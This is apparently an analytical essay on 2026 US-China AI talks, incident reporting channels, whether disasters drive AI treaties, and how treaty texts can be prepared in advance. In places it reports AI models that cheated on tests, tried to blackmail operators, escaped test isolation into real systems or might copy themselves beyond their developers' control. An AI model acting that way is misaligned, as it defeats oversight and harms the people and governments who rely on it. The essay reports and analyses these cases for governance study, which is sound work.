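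The most visible difference is the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's account uses "AI" throughout. The table also includes what officials said about the same subjects in November.

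| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Testing models before release | An expected subject of the dialogue | Not in the public summary |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

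The difference in names could affect which incidents are reported. If "SI" is only a new word for AI, the two texts describe the same channel. But most people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, and Bessent has spoken of incidents involving a country's "SI models". An American official could argue that the agreement did not cover an accident with an ordinary model, while a Chinese official, citing the other text, could complain that the United States had failed to report it.

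In China, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) includes the AI items as a small part of a long list, between cooperation against illegal drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta.

### Shenzhen, and a dialogue due in November

Bessent described his hopes for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He also said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

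Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the most ambitious account of the result, reporting that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for managing AI safety. Trump also said they had discussed superintelligence, though without defining it.

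The phrase "minimum guardrails" deserves little weight because BigGo Finance is a financial news aggregator, and the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains nothing like it. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reported this as Xi's proposal and did not say that the two leaders had agreed to it, although it did report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

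The understanding on military decisions is better sourced, but only on the US side. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his fuller remarks, which include more than one version of the promise. He went on to say that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

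These commitments differ in what they cover. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a defence system firing at an incoming missile. A rule about launching major operations would cover neither, since a human could order the attack and let machines carry it out. Neither version defines "involved", and a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is arguably involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

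The Shenzhen understanding extends far beyond nuclear weapons, the subject of the 2024 statement, but there is less evidence that both governments accepted it. In 2024 each government published the same commitment. This time the details come from an American cabinet member's television interview, and the Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed in person, but an understanding that only one party has described publicly is a poor basis for later accusing the other of breaking it.

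The separate dialogue due in November is harder to trace. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested that the reporter ask the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. With less than two weeks of November left, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. On 24 November Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as set for that month.

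By early December, there seems to have been no public report that the session took place. Officials could have met quietly, or the governments could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, which the American wording, "by November", would make slightly easier. Either way, nothing public indicates that the dialogue has settled how to test models or how to run the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Reuters and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

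### What would count as an incident?

A working incident channel needs rules on when to send a warning, who receives it and what happens next, but none of these is public. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning or what each side would tell the other, and EconoTimes found the same gaps in mid-November. By contrast, the short memorandum that created the 1963 hotline had an annex on cables and spare parts, and the 1986 nuclear convention required every party to name an office that could receive warnings at any hour.

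The incidents of 2026 show why a threshold would be difficult to write. All the companies in the disclosures are American. When OpenAI's model entered an Australian government service, Australia needed to know, but it is not obvious that China did. If the same model had entered a server in Shanghai, a prompt warning would have been valuable, because to China an accident in an American test would look much like an American cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in EconoTimes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, has this danger in mind when he argues that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a shared idea of how to respond.

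A rule to report only incidents that affect the other country would be simple and would resemble the one governments adopted after Chernobyl. But it would not cover a model that had copied itself to computers in unknown places, because nobody would know at first which countries it had reached. A rule to report every serious loss of control would cover that case, but it would also require each government to tell its main rival about failures inside its best laboratories. The public texts don't indicate which kind of rule the two governments want.

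Governments may also lack the information they need to warn each other. A reactor accident happens at a licensed plant overseen by a regulator, but private companies ran most of the AI tests that went wrong in 2026, and a government can pass on only what it has learned from them. Some of the facts also took weeks or months to establish. The British institute, for example, published its findings about three months after its July test. A prompt warning would often have to go out before anyone understood the cause, so the recipient would have to accept that it might be wrong.

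After an alert, the recipient might want technical details of the model or a promise to shut it down, and the sender might regard both as secret or as internal matters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even these.

### Did the incidents produce the agreement?

Both governments had planned the dialogue before Anthropic disclosed its first case, so the incidents did not create it. They had also agreed in 2024 on the principle of human control of nuclear weapons, so the Shenzhen understanding looks more like an extension of that principle than a response to models misbehaving in tests.

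If the incidents changed anything, it was most likely the channel. Bessent's proposal became public seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, and the leaders accepted it within days. Anyone who had followed the news that summer could see why a line for reporting AI accidents would be useful. But the reasons officials gave do not establish that the incidents led to the channel. Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", an argument about rivals misreading each other that would have made sense without any incident. No official on either side seems to have said publicly that the summer's events changed their mind.

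At the same summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on military contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make the countries' new stability last. On that view, the AI channel was part of a wider diplomatic programme, and the incidents at most helped to put it on the agenda.

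Several other alarming things happened in September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were slowing some of their work. Days before the summit, OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the state dinner for Xi. It is plausible, though so far only a guess, that the incidents had an indirect effect by worrying people in the industry who then had the administration's attention.

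The incidents probably had some influence on the channel's timing but none on the decision to talk, though no document has yet appeared that would settle the question. An American draft of the channel dated before 30 July would show that the incidents affected only the timing. An internal memo from August proposing a channel because of the Anthropic cases would show that they played a much larger role.

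There is also reason to expect a weak international response to this type of event. The obvious remedy for a test that leaks onto the internet is to isolate the test properly, which a company can do without a treaty. After the false alarm of November 1979, when a training scenario was mistaken for a real attack, the United States similarly moved its training scenarios off the live warning system. In 2026 models instead treated real systems as part of an exercise, but this too can be fixed without an international agreement.

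### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

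Bessent defended both parts of the American policy in one interview. He said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in the middle of an arms race, and the AI channel similarly requires little of either government. Neither has to slow a project, give up chips or admit inspectors. The proposal left out export controls, where concessions would be harder, from the start. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two countries might prefer "something relatively easy" in order to show results and build trust. He was contrasting farm trade with AI, which he considered one of the contentious subjects, but the governments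 seem to have taken the same approach within AI.

Rivalry could still damage the channel. A government that reports an accident reveals something about what its models can do and how badly its companies control them. In the 1980s American officials hesitated to join a system for reporting reactor incidents because they expected little from the Soviet Union in return. This time the United States made the proposal, even though all the companies in the summer's disclosures were American. That suggests the administration sees some value in being able to explain an accident quickly. It is unclear whether it would accept a duty to explain, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubted that the two countries could take "aggressive action together" while both valued AI as a means of competing.

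### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

Other governments have mostly made proposals. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to an ABC News caption, but a briefing creates no obligations. The main UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, date from a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, so they cannot be a response to the incidents.

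According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, and promised that China would keep talking to the United States. A larger UN role would give more influence to the many countries without a leading AI company. It would also suit China, which has been courting those countries, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules.

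Britain has the most specific plan. In a statement on 30 November titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will preside over the G20 in 2027 and intends to use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

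The second of those subjects would involve many governments, unlike the channel between the United States and China. Australia, whose Medicare service an American model entered, is a member of the G20 but is not part of that channel. Independent checks could be even more demanding, depending on who carries them out and whether a company may refuse them.

The incidents may not have prompted the compact, although the British government's own testers had been responsible for one of them. Burnham's stated worry was that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain had also been promoting international statements on AI safety since 2023, when it persuaded 27 other countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union to sign the Bletchley Declaration. The events of 2026 are most likely to have influenced the part of the compact on disclosing incidents.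 Once there is a text, a comparison with earlier British proposals could test this.

In September, a parliamentary committee asked for a British law on AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to a December report in Business Quarter. That delays domestic rules until after a negotiation that has barely begun. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will need both Trump and Xi to accept whatever it drafts.

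## Are AI agreements likely to wait for a disaster?

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 requires very little of either country. A binding agreement on how companies develop, test or release powerful AI models would require much more, and several writers expect governments to avoid one until there is a disaster. They may be right that governments will wait, but a disaster would not necessarily lead to an agreement.

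### The case that governments will wait

Chatham House argued in a March 2026 paper that substantial and lasting AI governance may emerge only in a crisis, "when the political costs of inaction clearly exceed the costs of coordination". The main obstacle is rivalry between the United States and China. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them through its own laws, so an international agreement offers it little. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and training methods. Whichever country first builds a system far more capable than people might gain an advantage that its rival could not match, so each sees slowing down as losing to the other.

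International institutions are too weak to overcome this. The UN generally cannot override states on technology, and negotiating by consensus tends to weaken agreements. Private companies hold most of the relevant information, and regulators lack the staff, computers and legal powers to check it. The paper cites an estimate that the largest cloud-computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. In 2023 Britain promised its new AI institute £100 million over two years, which those companies would spend in a little over two hours at that rate. The comparison is slightly unfair, since testing a model costs far less than building data centres. Chatham House also thinks governments increasingly disagree about which evidence to trust, so they may not even agree that a danger exists.

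Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what each government would gain. The United States wants many things from other countries, such as factories and military bases, but not help with AI, and it has no AI rules of its own that it wants others to copy. China could propose a treaty, but smaller countries would hesitate to support it for fear of losing access to American chips and models. These countries have little leverage themselves, and the United States and China may suspect them of using a treaty to catch up.

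Verification makes an agreement less attractive to governments. Researchers have made progress on ways to check compliance, but a government that regards its best models as strategic secrets may refuse a check that works. Even having to disclose how much computing power went into a model could give a rival useful information.

Leicht also thinks that governments' views of AI change faster than they can negotiate. The European Union's AI Act began as technical legislation on consumer markets. Once AI became politically prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers. They had little reason to trust the compromises the advisers had reached, and the law almost failed. Treaty negotiations lasting several years could be disrupted in the same way more than once.

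Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements that react to events, with leaders settling the details at emergency meetings. But such an event need not be a disaster. One of Leicht's main examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which governments signed after Britain could no longer afford to keep building warships and the United States had little need for more. Another is the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which came before Iran had a bomb. For AI, Leicht's possible triggers include a ruinously expensive arms race and mass migration after economic disruption, as well as AI-assisted attacks. These examples support the claim that governments will wait until their interests change, but those interests could change without a disaster.

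### Which premises still hold after 2026?

Leicht and Chatham House both wrote before the American and Chinese steps of that autumn. Chatham House's claim that rivalry had stalled discussions now looks weaker, as does Leicht's view that governments lack a shared awareness of the problem.

A sudden increase in what a model could do, rather than a disaster, led the U.S. and China to consider talks again. In May 2026, officials said they were quietly exploring an emergency channel because the release of Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, had alarmed both governments, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the earlier talks recalled that it had not seemed particularly interested, but said this had "all changed in the past few weeks". The summer's incidents are also less likely to have inspired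 the channel, since the White House was already considering one in May.

The premises about rivalry and verification have held up better. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne, and a government that believes it is far ahead has less to gain from limits on both sides. None of the public texts gives either country access to the other's models, and private companies still hold most of the information.

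MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. They would keep the hardest subjects out of the talks: export controls, policy on openly released models and Chinese access to American models. This is probably the best way to keep the two countries talking, but even if it succeeds, we will learn little about whether they would accept limits on their own AI development.

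A domestic law could undermine one of Leicht's premises without any international crisis. If Congress imposed binding safety rules on American developers, those companies would have a reason to want the same rules for their Chinese competitors, as American chemical companies did with limits on CFCs. But Congress might not pass such a law without a disaster.

Governments have started to agree on warnings and technical exchanges without a disaster, so the deadlock argument is too pessimistic about these measures. It is much more convincing about agreements that would require inspections or a slowdown.

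### Would a disaster be enough?

Earlier shocks suggest that an agreement is more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a trusted forum exists, interests align and a remedy is available. AI does badly on several of these conditions.

It would often be difficult to establish who or what caused an AI disaster. Scientists could trace the fallout from Chernobyl to a reactor. After an AI disaster, investigators would have to establish whether AI had made a real difference, whose model it was, and whether the fault lay with the model, the organisation that deployed it or somebody who misused it. A company that runs a model on its own computers may have records of what users asked, but it may also have deleted them. A careful attacker could divide the work among several accounts, or download a model and run it privately. The banking reforms after 2008 showed that governments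 may not need a complete answer, but they would at least need to agree that AI was an important cause. Otherwise they would regulate laboratories or power companies rather than AI.

Harm across borders is the easiest condition to meet. People in many countries use the same few models, so one fault could appear in all those countries at once. Shared harm may not do much to bring about an agreement, because COVID-19 harmed every country and governments still argued over who should share what.

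AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which had technical experts and the standing to bring hostile governments together. Chatham House does not think any existing body is well suited to managing a global AI crisis. The lack of such a body matters less if only two governments have to agree. American and Soviet delegates, for example, agreed on the hotline in private talks. It would matter more for a rule on openly released models, because developers in many countries can publish them.

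Whether American and Chinese interests align depends on what an agreement requires. Both countries would benefit from a warning that a dangerous model was loose, and neither wants terrorists to have better weapons. But a slowdown would require each to believe that the other had slowed down, and that requires inspections they have been unwilling to accept.

The last condition is that a remedy is available. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI companies unfavourably with NASA. After the Apollo fire of 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They fixed the design, and six of the seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast, its developer retrains it until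 the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

This is a serious weakness, but investigators can still replay an incident with a detail changed, as the UK AI Security Institute did, and learn what affects a model's behaviour even if the internal cause remains unknown. Governments can also adopt a useful remedy without a full explanation, just as people could see that the *Titanic* needed more lifeboats without knowing why it hit an iceberg.

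### Three possible disasters

Suppose an AI agent, through misuse or malfunction, shut down electricity grids in several countries for a week. Two smaller attacks without AI give some idea of the likely reaction, and neither led to a treaty. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The operator shut down the pipeline and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and drivers queued for petrol. The American attack made a greater impression on the public, although it damaged no equipment, because it disrupted so many people's daily lives.

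A week without power would be far worse, and it would most likely help governments agree to warn and assist each other, as they did in the 1986 nuclear conventions. They might also agree on common limits for AI agents that control essential services. They would be less likely to restrict the development of new models, since many would want better AI to defend their networks. If a hostile state had ordered the attack, they would probably blame that state and might retaliate before negotiating.

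The deliberate release of a pathogen designed with AI help would give governments a powerful common interest. Leicht includes it among the likely triggers because an attacker could work from any country. Some companies that make DNA to order already check requests against lists of dangerous sequences. The most natural result would be an agreement to make such checks compulsory everywhere, perhaps with restrictions on releasing models that can help design pathogens.

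Investigators might never establish that AI had been involved in an attack. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a designed virus might not show that its makers had used AI. A foiled plot could provide better evidence than a successful attack, because the police would have the suspects and perhaps their computers. But governments might prefer to keep such a near-miss secret.

*A model could escape its developer's control* by copying itself to outside computers and continuing to run there without anyone's permission. This event is the one most directly connected with the fear that people will lose control of AI. If the developer noticed, attribution could be quick, but other governments would depend on the company to admit what had happened. The two powers would have a strong common interest in finding the copies, whichever country the model came from.

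Such an escape would make the United States and China more likely to require reports through their incident channel, define a serious loss of control, and promise to help shut down copies of an escaped model. It could also lead to common standards for isolating models during tests. A ban on building more capable models would still be much harder to agree on, although this event would provide the strongest argument of the three for one.

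| | Grids fail in several countries | Pathogen designed with AI help | Model escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | AI's role may be clear, but not who was at fault | Poor, unless police catch the makers | Good, if the developer notices and reports it |
| Harm across borders | Certain | Very likely | Possible, but hard to establish early |
| Trusted forum | UN talks on cyberattacks | WHO, which the United States has left | US–China channel, with no public rules |
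| Aligned interests | Strong on warnings, weak on limits | Strong against terrorists | Strong on finding copies, weak on a slowdown |
| Available remedy | Warnings, repair teams, limits on agents | Checks on DNA orders | Better isolation, but no sure way to recall copies |
| Likeliest agreement | Notification and assistance | Compulsory checks on DNA orders | Duty to report and help with shutdown |

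These scores are rough and depend heavily on details such as who was hurt and how quickly the facts came out. In all three cases, the most likely agreement deals with warnings, emergency help or one specific route to harm. People who hope a disaster will stop the race to build more powerful AI are hoping governments will give up much more than they did after Chernobyl.

### Reasons not to count on a shock

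Changes in AI might be too gradual to alarm anyone. People get used to small changes, even when they add up to a large one. Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people perceived a bigger effect of climate change when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed gradually rising temperatures. *Will there be warning shots?* describes AI models that cheated on programming tasks, tried to blackmail their operators or attempted to escape in laboratory tests, and calls the public response a collective shrug. Each new incident can seem only slightly worse than those already in the news.

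The reaction to Mythos is a counterexample. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. That jump seems to have helped alarm two governments, so "collective shrug" no longer describes their response, though neither has agreed to limit what its companies build.

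Worse, the first unmistakable disaster may be too large to recover from. The book's website argues that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. If so, any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system, and governments might learn only how to control weaker systems. This argument depends on a disputed prediction about how AI will develop. If dangerous abilities appear gradually, in many competing models, some will probably fail in ways that reveal the danger while people can still respond. If the abilities appear suddenly, or a model can hide them, people may have no such chance. Even a survivable disaster could come at a bad time. A severe pandemic might occupy governments completely while AI companies continued to work.

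Hospitals, banks and armies may also depend on the model that fails, in which case switching it off could do more immediate damage than leaving it on. Governments would then be tempted to accept a quick repair, much as owners of old reactors resisted expensive changes after Fukushima. The later a warning comes, the bigger this problem is likely to be.

After a disaster, people may blame a single company. Its competitors would have a strong incentive to blame one careless firm or one bad model, and governments could respond with a fine or a recall. Sometimes that explanation would be correct. But if the same training methods had produced similar faults in other companies' models, punishing one developer would leave those models just as dangerous.

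Finally, a shock could speed up the AI race. After an AI-assisted pandemic, developers could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to design vaccines. After a military defeat in which the winner used superior AI, the loser would want to catch up. Either response might be justified, and better defences may save many lives, but both could still leave the world with more powerful models and no agreement on how to control them.

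Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 on their website to argue that the world is unprepared to act on a warning. Before the pandemic, some experts had warned about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments. Few researchers do this work, so a ban would have caused little disruption. As of August 2025, the research continued largely unrestricted around the world, and the subject had become more politically divisive.

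The example is a good one, but it does not show that governments did nothing. According to a note on the same page, the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research. The failure also differs from the Pandemic Agreement's, because governments did not agree to ban a few experiments even though that should have been much easier than reaching a bargain over vaccines.

The website's other example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan, but the United States also invaded Iraq, whose government some American officials had already wanted to remove. In the same way, politicians who already feared superintelligence might use a disaster caused by a much simpler AI to ban superintelligence. The example supports the claim that prepared people can direct the response to a shock, but it also shows that they can direct it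 at the wrong target.

### Is it wrong to hope for a warning shot?

Some people who worry about AI have said they want a warning shot. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, said, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it."

Suppose a disaster killed one million people but made governments act against a danger that might kill all eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the disaster would save more lives than it took if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility may expect a disaster to easily lower the risk by that much.

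However, the calculation holds only if the disaster would lower the risk. If it sped up the race or led governments to regulate the wrong thing, the million people would have died and everyone else would be in more danger. Past cases are not a reliable guide to which effect would be larger. Many people would also reject the calculation on principle, because it treats the victims as a means of persuading politicians, without their consent.

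A milder view is that some AI disaster is coming and it would be better for the first one to be small. Someone can hold this view without wanting anyone to be hurt, and while trying to prevent disasters of any size.

People who favour preparing for warning shots make a similar distinction between preparing for a disaster and wanting one. They say that such events are often tragedies, that nobody should try to cause one, and that a good strategy should work even if none occurs. *Will there be warning shots?* also advises against doing nothing and praying for a minor catastrophe, but urges governments to prepare to respond if one happens.

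The distinction can still blur in practice. Someone who has spent years preparing for a shock has a reason to exaggerate the next incident, and repeated false alarms would make governments less willing to listen. Such a person could also be tempted to leave a problem alone until it became dramatic. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a model should report it immediately, even if fixing it quietly means no government ever notices.

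## How can an agreement text be prepared before a shock?

A ready text seems to shorten the last stage of a negotiation, but it does not make governments willing to negotiate. Whoever writes one also has to guess what kind of event will make it useful. Wilkinson and colleagues call such texts "off-the-shelf" agreements and think they need three things:

- **A fixed core.** Governments settle the scope, the main obligations and the key terms in the first draft, along with a general approach to breaches.
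- **Modules.** Governments can choose the parts that match the sector and the harm, and can amend the agreement later.
- **Existing bodies.** Organisations that already monitor or enforce rules are ready to carry out the new ones.

Existing bodies can sometimes act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover a market failure caused by AI.

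The paper recommends including a general approach to enforcement in the core, which is in some tension with its advice to leave the hard questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until governments approve the text. Postponing these questions makes drafting easier, but they are often what stops an agreement, as with the Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex.

### The HFC draft and the Kigali Amendment

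The main example in the Chatham House paper is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that replaced CFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, governments reached agreement faster because a "fully drafted US-led amendment" had been ready for years.

The draft was certainly early. UNEP's *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009) contains a nine-page document, circulated on 17 September 2009, with a text from Canada, Mexico and the United States. But the three countries presented their text as a supplement to a proposal that two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, had submitted that spring, so calling the effort US-led is a little misleading.

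In the 2009 text, most of the dates and percentages are in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark wording they have not agreed, and the preamble is only a placeholder. The table compares this draft with the final version, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

| Provision | North American draft, 2009 | Kigali Amendment, 2016 |
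|---|---|---|
| Place in the protocol | New Article 2J and Annex F | The same |
| Gases covered | 20, plus one by-product | 17, plus the same by-product |
| First limit for developed countries | 90% of baseline from 2013 | 90% from 2019 for most |
| Final limit for developed countries | 15% from 2033 | 15% from 2036 |
| First limit for developing countries | 2016 | 2024 or 2028 |
| Final limit for developing countries | 15% from 2043 | 20% from 2045, or 15% from 2047 |
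| Ratifications needed | 20, or 70 for a ban on trade with outsiders | The same |

The proposed amendment kept the same structure for seven years, while nearly every date in it changed. Some of that continuity comes from the protocol, since earlier amendments had added new chemicals in much the same way. Even so, negotiators in 2016 could concentrate on dates, money and exemptions because they already knew what kind of amendment they were writing.

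It is harder to show that the draft produced a quick agreement. A list by IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute, shows that the North American countries and Micronesia proposed HFC amendments every year from 2010 to 2015. IISD's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), a detailed report on the Kigali meeting, records that governments failed to agree in 2012 and 2013 and first set up a group to negotiate on HFCs in November 2015. That month they adopted a plan for reaching an amendment, and they finished the amendment just over eleven months later. They created a group to write the legal text only in the week they finished, so the amendment was not ready to adopt in advance.

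Kigali also involved no shock, since no disaster or near-miss suddenly made governments care about refrigerants. The case supports a narrower claim than the paper's: an early draft can give a negotiation a lasting structure, even if the necessary governments take years to accept it. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that using a prepared text still depends on political will.

### Legal devices that save time

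Treaty lawyers have several ways to start an agreement before every detail is settled or every parliament has voted, but each involves giving something up to save time.

A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the specific ones to later protocols, as in the ozone agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses a proposal by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention on AI. It could cover safety, research and the sharing of benefits, with firmer duties where governments were more certain. However, a government can sign the framework, take credit for it and never accept a protocol that requires anything difficult. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend listing the protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them.

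Technical annexes hold lists, forms and numbers separately from the main text, so experts can update them without reopening the whole treaty. In the ozone regime, according to IISD, amendments need ratification but "adjustments" to existing controls take effect automatically. However, changing a number can matter more than changing an article, and officials may tighten or loosen an obligation without asking the parliament that approved the main text.

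A low ratification threshold lets willing states begin early. The nuclear notification convention of 1986 needed only three ratifications. The Kigali Amendment required 20 for its limits on HFCs and 70 for its ban on trade with countries outside the protocol. The higher number makes sense for a trade ban because a low threshold could let a small group impose penalties on everyone else. But three ratifications would mean little for an AI treaty if neither the United States nor China had joined.

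Provisional application is faster still. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree in some other way. A state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, unless the states have agreed otherwise. The Kigali Amendment also allowed any party to apply its HFC limits provisionally.

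Lawyers have argued about the article partly because of its history. According to the United Nations' *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013), early proposals referred to the "provisional entry into force" of treaties, and the conference that finished the Vienna Convention changed this to provisional "application". Gómez-Robledo (2018), in *The Provisional Application of Treaties*, writes that the legal effects of provisional application were not entirely clear. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2021 that it normally creates a binding obligation. Governments that treat it as a trial period can therefore face obligations they did not expect. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had applied provisionally but never ratified.

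Under another procedure, known as tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. The 1974 convention on safety at sea uses this procedure for most of its technical rules. Blocking an amendment normally requires objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. This prevents slow governments from holding up everyone else, but a government can become bound because an official missed a deadline. States usually insist on a right to opt out, which protects them but leaves different countries under different rules.

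Finally, a treaty can contain duties that begin only when something crosses a threshold. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest agreeing on "red lines" for AI in advance, so that crossing one would activate a procedure such as reporting threats from AI-designed biological weapons. Governments may accept a duty more easily while it is hypothetical. But somebody has to decide whether a line has been crossed, and the state responsible will have a strong reason to deny it. A developer may also avoid running the test that would reveal a problem.

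These devices are most useful when governments agree on what to do and don't want to wait for formalities, and much less useful when governments disagree about the obligation itself.

### Two drafts for AI

Two proposals from 2025 show how far preparation for an AI treaty has got. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wrote a treaty of 15 articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed others' proposals and then recommended their own "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", a list of provisions without treaty language.

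| | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Allow powerful models only if auditors find the risk acceptable |
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ training operations, approval needed from 10²² | Left to government AI safety institutes |
| Research | Bans work that could lead to superintelligence | No general ban |
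| Verification | Chip registers, inspectors at training sites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Audits, cloud-company reports, trade data, inspections |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing any pause |

Both drafts use computing power as a warning sign, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models and need many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. The drafts measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

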